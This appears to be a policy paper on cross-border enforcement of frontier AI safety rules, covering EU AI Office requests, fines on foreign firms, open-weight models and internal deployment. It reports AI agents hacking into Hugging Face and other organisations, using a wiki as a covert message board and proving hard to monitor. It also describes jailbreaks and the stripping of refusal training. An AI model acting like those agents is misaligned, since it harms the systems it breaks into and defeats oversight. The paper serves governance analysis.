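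*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a 2025 Carnegie Endowment paper by Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, proposes that the law focus on the companies that develop the most powerful models instead of on individual models. A company might be covered if it spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The paper argues that many risks depend on how a company behaves, including how it protects its secrets and uses models internally, and that the computing power used to train one model is a poor guide to those risks.

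This approach would work well for the Claude models below 10²⁶. If Anthropic's spending brought it under the law, its duties could extend to every model that might be dangerous, regardless of the size of the training run. The approach would also cover the start-up with billions in funding and no revenue. Anthropic's own framework includes part of this approach, a spending test. According to Mowshowitz in *AI #179 Part 2*, the FRONTIER Act in Congress reserves its full licensing scheme for companies with very large revenue and AI spending.

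A spending test could miss comparable developers abroad. Engineers cost less in Hangzhou than in San Francisco, and a local government might provide electricity or computing power cheaply. Two companies could then do the same research with the same number of chips, but only the American one would spend $1 billion. Lintang would report even lower spending if its parent lent it staff without charging for them. A law could reduce the problem by counting affiliates' spending and valuing subsidised resources at market prices, but someone would then have to audit the accounts in Beijing.

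A test based on all the computing power a company uses in a year would not be affected by differences in wages and prices between countries. It would count experiments and internal use as well as the final training run, so it could still cover an efficient developer with a large research programme. But a company that needed very little computing power to build a dangerous model would fall below this threshold too, so a regulator would need the authority to designate it individually.

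## Whether foreign developers comply and penalties can be enforced

Once the Commission has designated a model, the developer must give the Commission documents, tests and incident reports. But a company in Hangzhou with no European office can ignore the Commission's letters. Equal enforcement depends on what the Commission can do in response and whether it could do the same to a company in San Francisco.

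### The AI Office's first four months

Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, but that can't be right, because Borak (2026) reported them on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed the first use of the new powers that same week, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

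The requests went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. The Commission gave 30 as the total for safety and copyright combined, according to Boursorama's *après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises*, although Mondaq says that all of the companies were asked about training data. In October, Virkkunen said that about ten companies with the most advanced models had received questions about safety and about 20 had received questions about copyright and training data (TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*). The safety questions covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The copyright questions went to companies that hadn't published the required summary of their training data and had stayed out of informal talks with the AI Office.

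At first the Commission wouldn't name the companies or their countries. Virkkunen later confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies were among them, according to dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). She didn't name the Chinese companies.

Although the letters were titled "Simple request for information", a developer that ignores a request about its model risks a fine. The Act does let a company ignore a simple request about an AI system, according to Mondaq.

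The second round was about the summer's incidents, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and Anthropic's models entered the systems of three organisations. Both companies had told the Commission before the news became public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. On 6 November the AI Office asked them how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and what had happened in Europe, Virkkunen told reporters (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). It also asked how they had changed their safety practices and about reports that new models are harder to monitor, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

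Virkkunen said that the companies had answered the first round and filed incident reports, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. The companies themselves sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing. Reports that are filed can also be hard to judge. KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) reports that OpenAI filed one after its agents used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board, but that the Commission wouldn't say when it received it.

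By early December the Commission had not fined a developer under the Act's model rules or restricted a model. In September its spokesman warned that it could recall models "in extreme cases". On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported plans to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic Over Agents* (2026), a blog summary of Euronews's reporting. The Act exempts some research, but Bloomberg's sources think the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

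Four months is too short a time to conclude that the AI Office is weak. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* says that the Commission prefers technical talks with developers and keeps its formal powers for cases where talks fail. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, quotes Chloé Touzet of the safety group SaferAI, who thinks the first three to six months will probably set the tone for years. That would give the Commission until about February to set it.

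Staffing could slow enforcement. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reported that 40 people worked on AI safety before the powers took effect. The Commission has since added 38 people to the office, according to an Associated Press report on KIRO 7's website. That is probably enough staff to read ten companies' answers, but perhaps not to investigate several companies at once.

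Developers also have an incentive to keep incidents quiet. OpenAI and Anthropic have faced the most questions partly because they disclosed what their agents did. A developer in any country that did not disclose its incidents would have faced fewer questions over the autumn. An open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, asks the EU to build the capacity to check what developers declare, including how much computing power they use. Without that capacity, the AI Office will know most about the companies that cooperate.

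### Signatures, representatives and frameworks

The Code of Practice gives some idea of which developers are willing to deal with the AI Office:

| Home state | Signed in full | Signed in part | Not signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI | xAI, the safety chapter only | Meta |
| France | Mistral | | |
| Canada | Cohere | | |
| China | | | DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu |

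Whether a company has signed is weak evidence of whether the Commission could collect a fine from it. Neither Meta nor Zhipu has signed. Meta has a large office in Dublin and earns billions from European advertisers, so the Commission would have plenty to seize, but most of Zhipu's staff and property are in China.

It's hard to tell which foreign developers have appointed an authorised representative, because the Act doesn't require them to publish the representative's name. Mätzler writes that the AI Office now expects every foreign provider to have one. Firms like Mätzler's sell this service, so a developer can get a European address fairly cheaply without owning anything there worth seizing.

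California's SB 53 has so far provided little evidence of whether foreign developers will comply. The law requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, and no Chinese developer is known to have done so. These companies may be ignoring the law, or it may not cover them, since published figures put Chinese models well below its threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

### Clearview, DeepSeek and 4chan

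European regulators have more experience with foreign companies in other areas of law, and the results are mixed.

Clearview AI, a New York company, copied billions of photographs of faces from the web and sells police forces a tool for searching them. Many of the photographs show Europeans who never agreed to this, and several data protection authorities found that Clearview had broken the GDPR. Italy, Greece and France each fined the company €20 million in 2022. France added €5.2 million in 2023 because Clearview hadn't shown that it was obeying the first decision, and the Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in 2024. These penalties total €95.7 million.

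Clearview doesn't appear to have paid any of its European fines. The company says it has no office or customers in the EU, and its chief legal officer called the Dutch decision unenforceable. In October 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint against Clearview and its managers, arguing that the authorities had found no way to enforce their fines and bans. A criminal case might work better, because managers could face arrest if they travel to Europe.

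Britain spent years litigating whether its data law applied to Clearview. The Information Commissioner fined the company about £7.5 million in May 2022. A tribunal cancelled the fine in October 2023. It ruled that British data law did not cover Clearview's work because the company's customers were foreign police and security agencies. Two years later, a higher tribunal disagreed and sent the case back to the lower one.

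Clearview did change its business after a lawsuit in the United States. In 2022 it settled a case under Illinois's biometric privacy law by agreeing not to sell access to its face database to most private companies nationwide. An Illinois court could enforce that promise against a New York company because American courts must generally honour each other's judgments.

DeepSeek is a closer example of a foreign AI developer. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority asked the Chinese company what it did with Italians' personal data. DeepSeek answered that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it. On 30 January the authority ordered it to stop processing Italian users' data but didn't fine it. By then the app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores, but people could still open the website.

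A year later DeepSeek was more cooperative. Italy's competition authority had opened a separate case because the company didn't warn users clearly enough that its chatbot could make things up. The authority closed the case in January 2026, after DeepSeek made binding commitments to improve the warnings. South Korea had got results faster. DeepSeek suspended new downloads there in February 2025 at the privacy regulator's request, appointed a local agent and changed its privacy policy, and downloads resumed in April. A company that wants users in a country has a reason to cooperate with its regulators, even if they could never collect a fine.

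Ofcom, the British communications regulator, asked 4chan, an American message board, for the assessment of illegal-content risks that Britain's Online Safety Act requires. 4chan didn't provide it, and in October 2025 Ofcom fined it £20,000, plus £100 a day for up to 60 days. In March 2026 Ofcom added fines totalling £520,000, mostly because the site had no age checks. 4chan's lawyer had already said it wouldn't pay, and the site has sued Ofcom in a federal court in Washington. 4chan has no British office, and because its users reach it through a browser, Ofcom couldn't ask Apple to remove an app.

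Ofcom has done better with some other small foreign sites. Several file-sharing services it investigated ended the breach by blocking British visitors, without paying a fine.

Google, by contrast, changed its service after the Commission fined it €890 million in July 2026 under the Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest online platforms. By September, its search results no longer favoured its own services, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Google and 4chan are both American, so nationality can't explain why only Google changed. Google has offices, staff and a large advertising business in Europe.

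Lintang falls somewhere between DeepSeek and Google. It would like to keep its German customers, but it could leave within a week.

### Why foreign courts don't collect fines

If the Commission fined Lintang the full €60 million, the EU treaties would require national courts to enforce the decision much as they would a judgment. German bailiffs could then seize Lintang's property in Germany or the money that German customers owe it. If Lintang sells €20 million a year in the EU and bills monthly, its EU customers owe it about €1.7 million at any one time, less than 3 percent of the fine. With EU sales of €200 million, they would owe it about 28 percent of the fine. Either way, Lintang would presumably stop selling on credit as soon as the first seizure happened.

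To collect the rest of the money, the Commission would need help from Singapore's courts, which it almost certainly wouldn't get. Courts in common-law countries refuse to enforce foreign penalties. Chief Justice John Marshall of the US Supreme Court wrote in 1825 that "The Courts of no country execute the penal laws of another". Most US states have adopted a uniform law for recognising foreign money judgments, but it excludes fines and taxes. Chinese courts can recognise foreign civil judgments under a treaty or on the basis of reciprocity, but a regulator's fine isn't a civil judgment.

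Damages are easier to enforce across borders than fines. The EU and Singapore both belong to the Hague Convention on Choice of Court Agreements. If Lintang's contract with a German hospital gave German courts exclusive jurisdiction and the hospital won damages, a Singapore court would normally have to enforce the judgment. This is a reason to let people sue developers that break the floor, in addition to imposing public fines. But it would mostly help business customers, since a third party harmed by the model would have no contract with Lintang.

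Getting information from foreign developers can be as hard for regulators as collecting fines. China's Data Security Law forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without official approval. Beijing could read this as covering a request for training records from the EU's AI Office. A Chinese developer that wanted to comply might then have to disobey either Beijing or the EU, and would probably obey Beijing.

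### Shield laws and retaliation

Some American lawmakers want to do more than refuse to collect foreign fines. The SPEECH Act of 2010 set a precedent by stopping American courts from recognising foreign defamation judgments that fall short of American protections for free speech. 4chan's dispute with Ofcom inspired a Wyoming bill, the GRANITE Act, that proposed letting Americans sue foreign governments that try to enforce censorship orders against them.

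These measures are mostly about speech, so their effect on a safety floor would depend on what the floor requires. An order to make a model refuse certain questions looks a bit like censorship, and a developer's lawyers would certainly argue that it is. They would find it much harder to argue this about an order to protect model weights from theft. American politicians would therefore have less to object to in a floor that concentrated on tests and security.

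Trade retaliation is a bigger threat, because it can hurt a regulator's whole economy. In February 2025, President Trump signed a memorandum threatening tariffs on countries whose fines and digital rules burden American companies. That June, Canada dropped its tax on digital services a day before the first payments were due, because Trump had broken off trade talks over it. In December, the US trade representative named European companies, including Mistral, that might face restrictions if the EU didn't change course. After the Google fine this July, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price", as Soares reports.

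The EU imposed the Google fine anyway, and Google changed its search results. The EU's market is evidently large enough for it to withstand some pressure. Singapore or Kenya would find it much harder to fine OpenAI, even with an identical law.

The European Commission can collect fines more easily from American developers, because they have more assets in Europe to seize, but doing so may start a trade dispute. Fining a small Chinese developer might cause less trouble with Washington but bring in no money. If the Commission pursued only companies that could pay, American politicians could fairly complain that it was enforcing a neutral law mainly against Americans.

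### Non-discrimination in trade law

That complaint could also reach the World Trade Organization. Its agreement on services requires each member to treat services from any other member no less favourably than similar services from anywhere else. In sectors it has agreed to open, a member must also treat foreign suppliers no less favourably than its own. A rule that names no country can still break these obligations if it shifts the conditions of competition against foreign suppliers.

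A safety floor that applies the same tests to Mistral, OpenAI and Zhipu should mostly comply with the agreement. Where it doesn't, the agreement has exceptions for measures necessary to protect public order, life and health, as long as the state doesn't use them to discriminate arbitrarily.

A dispute over online gambling is the best guide to how this works. Antigua complained that the United States banned its betting sites, and in 2005 the WTO's Appellate Body accepted that the American laws were necessary to protect public morals. But it found that the United States hadn't shown that it applied them evenly, because another American statute appeared to let domestic companies take remote bets on horse races. The Appellate Body rejected Antigua's other argument, that American prosecutors pursued foreign sites and left domestic ones alone, because a handful of cases didn't prove a pattern.

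That is somewhat reassuring for the Commission. If it fined OpenAI this winter and hadn't yet fined Zhipu, one case would hardly show discrimination. Fining only American companies for ten years would be harder to defend, unless the Commission could show that it had tried to enforce the rules against non-American companies too.

Trade law is also hard to enforce. The WTO allowed Antigua to retaliate by up to $21 million a year, but the United States still didn't open its market. The WTO's Appellate Body has had too few judges to hear appeals since December 2019 because the United States has blocked appointments, so a country that loses a case can file an appeal that can't currently be heard.

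### Limits on American states

California, New York and Illinois face further limits, because the US Constitution restricts what a state can do to companies elsewhere.

A state's courts need personal jurisdiction over the company, which usually means that the company must have deliberately done business in the state and that the case must relate to that business. In *J. McIntyre Machinery v. Nicastro* (2011), a metal-shearing machine injured a worker in New Jersey. The English manufacturer sold its machines through an American distributor, and at most four ended up in New Jersey. The Supreme Court held that the worker couldn't sue the manufacturer in New Jersey because it hadn't aimed its business at the state.

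Illinois courts would probably have jurisdiction over a case about the service Lintang sells to customers in Illinois. New York courts would have a weaker claim to jurisdiction if the state's only link to Lintang is the Manhattan bank that downloaded the weights. Some courts have become more willing to take jurisdiction over online businesses based elsewhere. In *Briskin v. Shopify* (2025), a federal appeals court let a Californian sue the Canadian company Shopify in California over tracking software it had installed on his phone.

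If Congress set a safety floor, the federal government could bring into court some foreign developers that California can't. In *Fuld v. Palestine Liberation Organization* (2025), the Supreme Court held that the Constitution limits jurisdiction over foreign defendants less strictly for the federal government than for the states.

Companies can also invoke the dormant Commerce Clause, which stops states from discriminating against commerce from other states or burdening it too heavily. *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) made this argument much weaker. California had banned the sale of pork from the offspring of sows kept in very small pens. Nearly all the pork Californians eat comes from other states, so farmers there would bear most of the cost. The producers argued that California was in effect regulating farms in Iowa. The Supreme Court rejected their challenge, holding that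 large effects in other states are not enough to strike down a law that treats local and outside producers alike.

The same reasoning can support an AI safety law that sets conditions for models offered in the state. If California can ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in cramped pens, it can presumably also ban models that nobody has tested for help with nerve agents. The decision gives less protection to a law that covers models with no link to the state, because the justices distinguished California's pork rule from laws that directly regulate transactions wholly outside the state. That could be a problem for SB 53 if a court read the statute literally.

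*Ross* was also about trade between American states. The Supreme Court has been stricter when a state interferes with foreign commerce, where it wants the country to speak with one voice. In *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000), it struck down a Massachusetts law that penalised companies doing business in Burma, because the law interfered with federal sanctions. A state floor that applied equally to all developers would be much less likely to be struck down than one that singled out Chinese developers.

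Congress could make most of this irrelevant by overriding the state laws, but so far it hasn't. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a freeze on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but a president can't repeal a state law by executive order. California's law remains in force, and New York's and Illinois's take effect on 1 January 2027. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres, according to Uuk. Congress therefore looks less likely than it did a year ago to override the state laws without replacing them, though Trump could still veto anything stricter.

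### Leverage without the fine

If the Commission can't collect from Lintang, it can still put pressure on the companies and people Lintang needs in Europe.

App stores are the easiest place to start enforcement, because Apple and Google control nearly all of them and have a great deal to lose in Europe. The DeepSeek cases in Italy and South Korea suggest that companies take notice when their apps are removed. In June 2025, Berlin's data protection commissioner reported DeepSeek's app to both stores as illegal content. The stores had to consider the report but could decide for themselves whether to remove the app. This leverage works best against consumer chatbots, because a business such as a German engineering firm can send queries straight from its own software without an app.

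**Payment firms** can do more damage to a company that depends on foreign customers. In October 2006 the United States passed a law against processing payments for illegal online gambling. PartyGaming, a poker company based in Gibraltar, stopped taking American players for real money almost at once, although they had provided most of its revenue. In 2009 it agreed to pay American prosecutors $105 million. Losing EU customers would hurt Lintang much less, since they provide perhaps 1 to 10 percent of its turnover.

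If a developer serves its model from European data centres or through an American company's cloud, the cloud host can switch the service off, and its European assets give it a reason to cooperate with regulators. Lintang serves its German customers from Malaysia, so the Commission would have to persuade a Malaysian data centre to act against a large tenant.

Local customers may be the best target for penalties. In 2021 Sweden's data protection authority fined the Swedish police 2.5 million kronor for using Clearview illegally. The police were within Sweden's jurisdiction, so the fine could be enforced. If the EU made it illegal for companies to use a model that the Commission had ordered off the market, a German hospital would drop Lintang whether or not Lintang cooperated. Large companies have legal departments that try to keep them from breaking such rules. Individuals are harder to police,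 and nobody would want to fine a student for using a banned chatbot for homework.

Blocking is the last resort. Under the Online Safety Act, Ofcom can ask a court to order payment and advertising companies to stop dealing with a site, or internet providers to block it. The AI Act's powers over models mainly target the developer, so the Commission would need national law or new legislation to do the same. Blocking keeps out most casual users, but anyone with a virtual private network, which makes a connection appear to come from another country, can get around it in minutes.

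The EU could also require every developer without enough assets in the EU to deposit a sum, say 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, before selling there. The Commission could then take a fine from the deposit without asking a court in Singapore to enforce it. The rule could be worded to cover EU and foreign companies alike, since a Paris start-up with few assets would also have to pay. But most of the companies paying would be foreign, so the rule would invite the same trade complaint that Antigua brought, and Lintang might decide that €20 million of sales did not justify a €60 million deposit.

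## Open-weight models and models kept for internal use

A deposit, like the removal of an app or the seizure of customers' payments, works only while Lintang wants to sell something in Europe. These measures do little about weights that anyone can download or a model that Lintang uses only internally.

### Why nobody can recall published weights

When the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5, the company could comply quickly because every request went through its servers. Suppose the Commission asks Lintang to withdraw its open-weight model a month after release. Lintang can delete the files from the American website, but everyone who downloaded them still has a working copy and can pass it on. The copies run without a connection to Lintang, so the company doesn't know who has one.

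Publishing a model's weights also removes most of its safeguards. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK AI Security Institute, points out that monitoring, filters and bans on abusive users all require control over access to the model. The main remaining safeguard is refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests. Anyone who has the weights can often undo this with a little more training.

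Some open-weight models help with potentially harmful tasks without anyone having to remove their safeguards. DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused the Institute's cybersecurity tasks, but testers overcame the refusals by repeating the request a few times. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks in an evaluation by the safety group SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

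Leaving texts about dangerous viruses, for example, out of the training data is a more lasting safeguard, though a determined user could train some of that knowledge back in. Either way, a floor for open-weight models has to apply before the weights are published, while the developer and its home state have nearly all the control. Amazon published the weights of its Ergo model on 1 December 2026, and the US government cannot recall them, just as the Chinese government cannot recall those of GLM-5.2.

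### How far open models are behind

If a safety floor covered only closed models, a criminal could wait for an open model with the same abilities. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, estimates the wait by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached an open model's score on a general index. On 3 December, the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American open model, Ergo, was 177 days behind.

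Open-weight models are further behind closed models in cyberattack skills. In October, GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. In July, AISI put GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for the open models it tested through most of 2025. On short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models four months older. In a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model nearly seven months older.

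A model can score well overall and still be weak in one dangerous skill. Kimi K3 came close to the best closed models on popular benchmarks but was far behind them in a British cybersecurity test, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*. A model with a weaker general score could also be strong in a dangerous skill, and the cybersecurity results don't measure how far open models are behind in biology.

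In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) argued in June that there was little point left in debating who may use the strongest closed models. That seems too strong, because CAISI, the US testing body, found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable in cybersecurity than the strongest closed American models, and half a year is long enough for a hospital to replace some of its vulnerable software.

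But defenders would have to use the time well. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 per attack, before users had received the fixes.

A floor could also unintentionally shorten the gap between closed and open models. If mandatory tests delayed closed models by 60 days and open developers kept their current pace, Raschka's 93-day gap would shrink to 33 days. The effect would probably be smaller, because open developers learn a lot from closed models and would have to wait for them too. Even a smaller effect is a good reason to apply the same tests to both.

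### Who answers in the EU for weights from abroad

Uploading weights for download in the EU counts as placing the model on the market. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the provider is the developer that uploads the weights, not the site that stores the files. If Lintang published its weights in the course of a commercial activity, it would therefore have to meet the full Article 55 duties for them, even if it had no paying customers in Europe.

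Developers of smaller open models have much lighter duties. If a model has no systemic risk and its licence lets anyone use, change and share it freely, a foreign developer needs no authorised representative and no technical documentation for the AI Office. It still needs a copyright policy and a summary of its training data. Pretraining estimates put GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5 below the threshold for systemic risk. The EU may therefore have no local contact for either model, unless later training took it over the threshold or the Commission designates it as having systemic risk.

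However, the exemption applies only if the licence is truly free. A developer that charges for commercial use loses it, according to *EU AI Act*, a note by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. Under the guidelines, so does a developer whose licence requires very large companies to ask for separate permission. A developer may verify its users' identities, but not in a way that discriminates unfairly by country of origin.

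Many companies download a model and train it further. The European Commission considers such a company the provider of the new version only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its rough test is whether the further training used more than a third as much compute as the original training.

Suppose Lintang's model took 6 × 10²⁵ operations to train, and a Munich firm adapts it to write hospital letters. The firm would become the provider of its version only if the adaptation used more than 2 × 10²⁵ operations, which would take 750 H100 chips more than two years. If the firm doesn't know Lintang's figure and can't estimate it, the limit falls to a third of the EU's systemic-risk threshold, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which the same chips could perform in a little over four months. So if Lintang keeps its training compute secret, its customers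 are more likely to take on its legal duties.

The test also misses the removal of a model's refusals, the change that matters most for safety, because removing them takes a tiny fraction of the original compute. The Commission could still argue that this significantly changes the systemic risk, since the one-third figure is only indicative, but it would first have to find the person who did it.

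Lintang could instead exclude the EU in its licence. The exclusion has to be "clear and unequivocal", and a line in the licence might not be enough if Lintang left the download open to everyone. The law firm Slaughter and May raises a similar doubt about AI systems, whose providers may have only their usage terms to show that use in the EU was unauthorised.

| What happens | Provider of the model in the EU |
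|---|---|
| Lintang publishes the weights without excluding the EU | Lintang |
| A Munich firm adapts them lightly and sells a product | Still Lintang; the firm answers for the product |
| The firm retrains the model with more than a third of the original compute | The firm, for its own version |
| Lintang excludes the EU, and the firm builds a product anyway | The firm |
| Lintang excludes the EU, and a student in Munich downloads the weights | Probably nobody |

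Most firms would choose another model rather than take on Lintang's duties. The exclusion would therefore mainly stop law-abiding businesses from using the model, while a criminal in Munich could download the weights as easily as before.

### Duties for sites and clouds

The sites that host weights are often easier for regulators to reach than the developers. Moonshot published Kimi K3 on Hugging Face, an American platform with an office in Paris. A duty on Hugging Face would also cover Lintang's model and Amazon's equally, wherever the developers were headquartered.

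The simplest duty for hosting sites would be to remove a model once an authority has ordered it off the market. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires these sites to deal with notices of illegal content, so this duty would add little work, but removal would usually come too late to stop copies from spreading. In 2023 the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model leaked onto a file-sharing network about a week after Meta began giving researchers access, and copies spread faster than Meta could have them taken down.

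A site could do more by withholding a large new model until the developer had filed its safety tests. An authority could also test the downloaded weights. The number of models should be manageable if the duty covers only the largest. Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox, counted 16 notable open releases, according to the Tom's Hardware article *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. But Lintang could publish on a Chinese site such as Alibaba's ModelScope instead, and a German engineer could download the model from there almost as easily.

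Cloud companies may be more useful, because the best open models are too big for most people to run. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and the setup Mozilla describes for serving it uses at least 64 AI chips. A criminal with a copy would probably have to rent computing power. Some cloud companies sell access to open models they host. These companies can filter answers, check customers' identities and drop a dangerous model, much as a closed developer can.

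Other cloud companies rent out servers and can't easily see which model a customer is running. Requiring them to check would worry customers who keep trade secrets or medical records on those servers. Rules for cloud companies would also become less effective as smaller models improved, because people could run capable models on their own computers. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models that run on consumer graphics cards were a year or less behind the best models.

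An outright ban on open weights would sacrifice many more benefits than requiring tests before publication and requiring cloud providers to drop models that fail. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. Mozilla campaigns for open models, but AISI lists some of the same benefits that Mozilla does. A hospital can run an open model without sending patient data to anyone, and AISI needs access to weights for some of its own safety research. The testing and cloud requirements would preserve most of these benefits, but they would not stop a developer willing to publish elsewhere.

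### Models that nobody sells

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face using an unreleased model. A rule that applied only when a model went on sale would not have required anyone to test this one first, even though the model could harm people in countries where nobody had bought it.

Developers often use a model internally for some time before they release it. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it (Pistillo, 2025, *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*). Employees may use such a model to write code, review security or design the next model, often with fewer safeguards than a released version would have. A company can also use a model internally without ever releasing it.

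Stijn Huijts, of the law firm Geradin Partners, reads the EU AI Act as generally excluding internal research models and pre-market testing. On that reading, an incident in a controlled test could fall outside the rules. His reading has good support in the Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market.

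Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, has claimed the opposite, that the Act covers a model's whole life cycle. The guidelines give her claim some support. Under the guidelines, the life cycle begins with the large pre-training run, the main stage of training, and providers of models with systemic risk are expected to assess and reduce the risks from then on.

Huijts and Virkkunen could both be right, but about different models. Pistillo, of the evaluation group Apollo Research, warns against confusing the duties that apply before a covered model's release with the question of whether the Act covers a purely internal model at all. If Lintang later sells a model in Germany, its duties arguably began at the start of training. If it deletes the model after a bad test, it may never have had any duties. Lintang might not decide which to do until after an accident, so the rule is hard to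 apply when it would be most useful.

The guidelines narrow the gap by counting everything a developer builds from one large pre-training run as the same model. If Lintang sells a model in Germany and its engineers use a version with fewer safeguards, the internal version is probably covered too. But a new pre-training run produces a new model, which may be much more capable than anything on sale.

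Using a model internally also counts as placing it on the market if that use is essential to a service for others, so a model that screens questions from Lintang's German customers would probably be covered. A model that designs next year's product would be a harder case, because the customers don't depend on it yet.

Pistillo draws further arguments from the Act's rules on AI systems, the finished applications built on models. These rules cover a foreign company that supplies a system "for own use in the Union", so an American developer whose engineers in Dublin use an internal system might come under the Act. Lintang would not, because its engineers are all in Singapore. Extending this argument to the models inside those systems requires another legal step.

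Pistillo considers the question open but concludes that the Act is best read as covering internal use, except where a company develops and uses the model solely for scientific research. Much would depend on whether using AI to build a commercial product counts as scientific research, and developers would argue that it does.

The Code of Practice gives the AI Office another way to learn about internal use. A signatory's report on a model must describe how the company has used it to develop or evaluate other models. It must also outline how the company plans to develop the model further over the next six months, including with the help of other AI. The signatory may continue to develop or use the model only if it judges the risks acceptable. The AI Office gets this information from OpenAI and Google, but not from DeepSeek or Zhipu, which haven't signed the code.

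### California's rule and the incentive to keep models internal

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to assess and manage the catastrophic risks from using their own frontier models internally, including models they never sell, and to explain in a published framework how they do so. They must also send the state's emergency services office a summary of any such assessments every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule.

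California's duties covering models kept for internal use, like the law's other main duties, apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the developer decides how much risk is acceptable. California can enforce these duties against a company in San Francisco, but it has no practical way to find out what a company in Hangzhou does with an unreleased model.

In November 2026, Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both had internal models far more powerful than their public ones. Many employees no longer believed the strongest could be released safely, and the companies had found them hard to control in internal tests. Raschka's figures compare open models only with closed models that the public can use, and he notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private. The companies' lead over open developers is therefore probably longer than 93 days.

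If a floor applied only at release, a company that expected to fail the tests could withhold the model and use it to speed up its own research. Axios reported that staff were already debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and the attack on Hugging Face supports that.

The EU could let a developer sell models in Europe only if the models it used internally also met the floor. OpenAI and Google would find this hard to refuse, because they earn a lot of money in Europe. But someone would have to check what they did with unreleased models, and placing evaluators inside a company, as Amodei proposes, requires either the company's consent or an order from its home state. A company with no European sales could ignore the condition.

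Suppose Lintang has left the EU market, and one of its internal agents hacks a hospital in Hamburg. The AI Act would probably give the Commission no claim against the company. The hospital could sue for damages, though it has no contract with Lintang and would struggle to collect in Singapore. German prosecutors could open a hacking case, but the main German offences require intent, and nobody at Lintang told the agent to attack. Singapore could have required Lintang to test the agent before connecting it to the internet.

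## Whether one technical test can be applied and checked everywhere

Even if Singapore required Lintang to test its agents, German officials would have to decide whether to believe the results. They might prefer to run the tests themselves, especially if Singapore had no such rule. How much they could learn without Singapore's help depends on how much access they have to the model.

### Four levels of access

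1. Public interface. The examiner opens an account and sends the model questions like any other customer. This shows how the public version behaves, but the developer's filters may hide what the model underneath can do. A developer that recognised the account could also give it a safer version.
2. Downloaded weights. The examiner runs the model on its own machines, repeats a test as often as it likes, removes the refusals and studies the model's internals. Anyone else with the same files can repeat the work.
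3. The developer's records. These show how much computing power the training took, what the developer left out of the training data and what has gone wrong since. The examiner has to trust that the records are complete.
4. Presence inside the company. The examiner questions engineers, follows a training run, tests models that only the staff use and checks who can copy the weights.

The first two don't require anyone in Singapore to agree. The other two require the company's consent or an order it can't safely ignore, usually from its home state.

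### American tests of Chinese models

CAISI, the US testing body, has examined Chinese models for more than a year. In September 2025, it published results for three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The widest gap was in safeguards. When testers used a common jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

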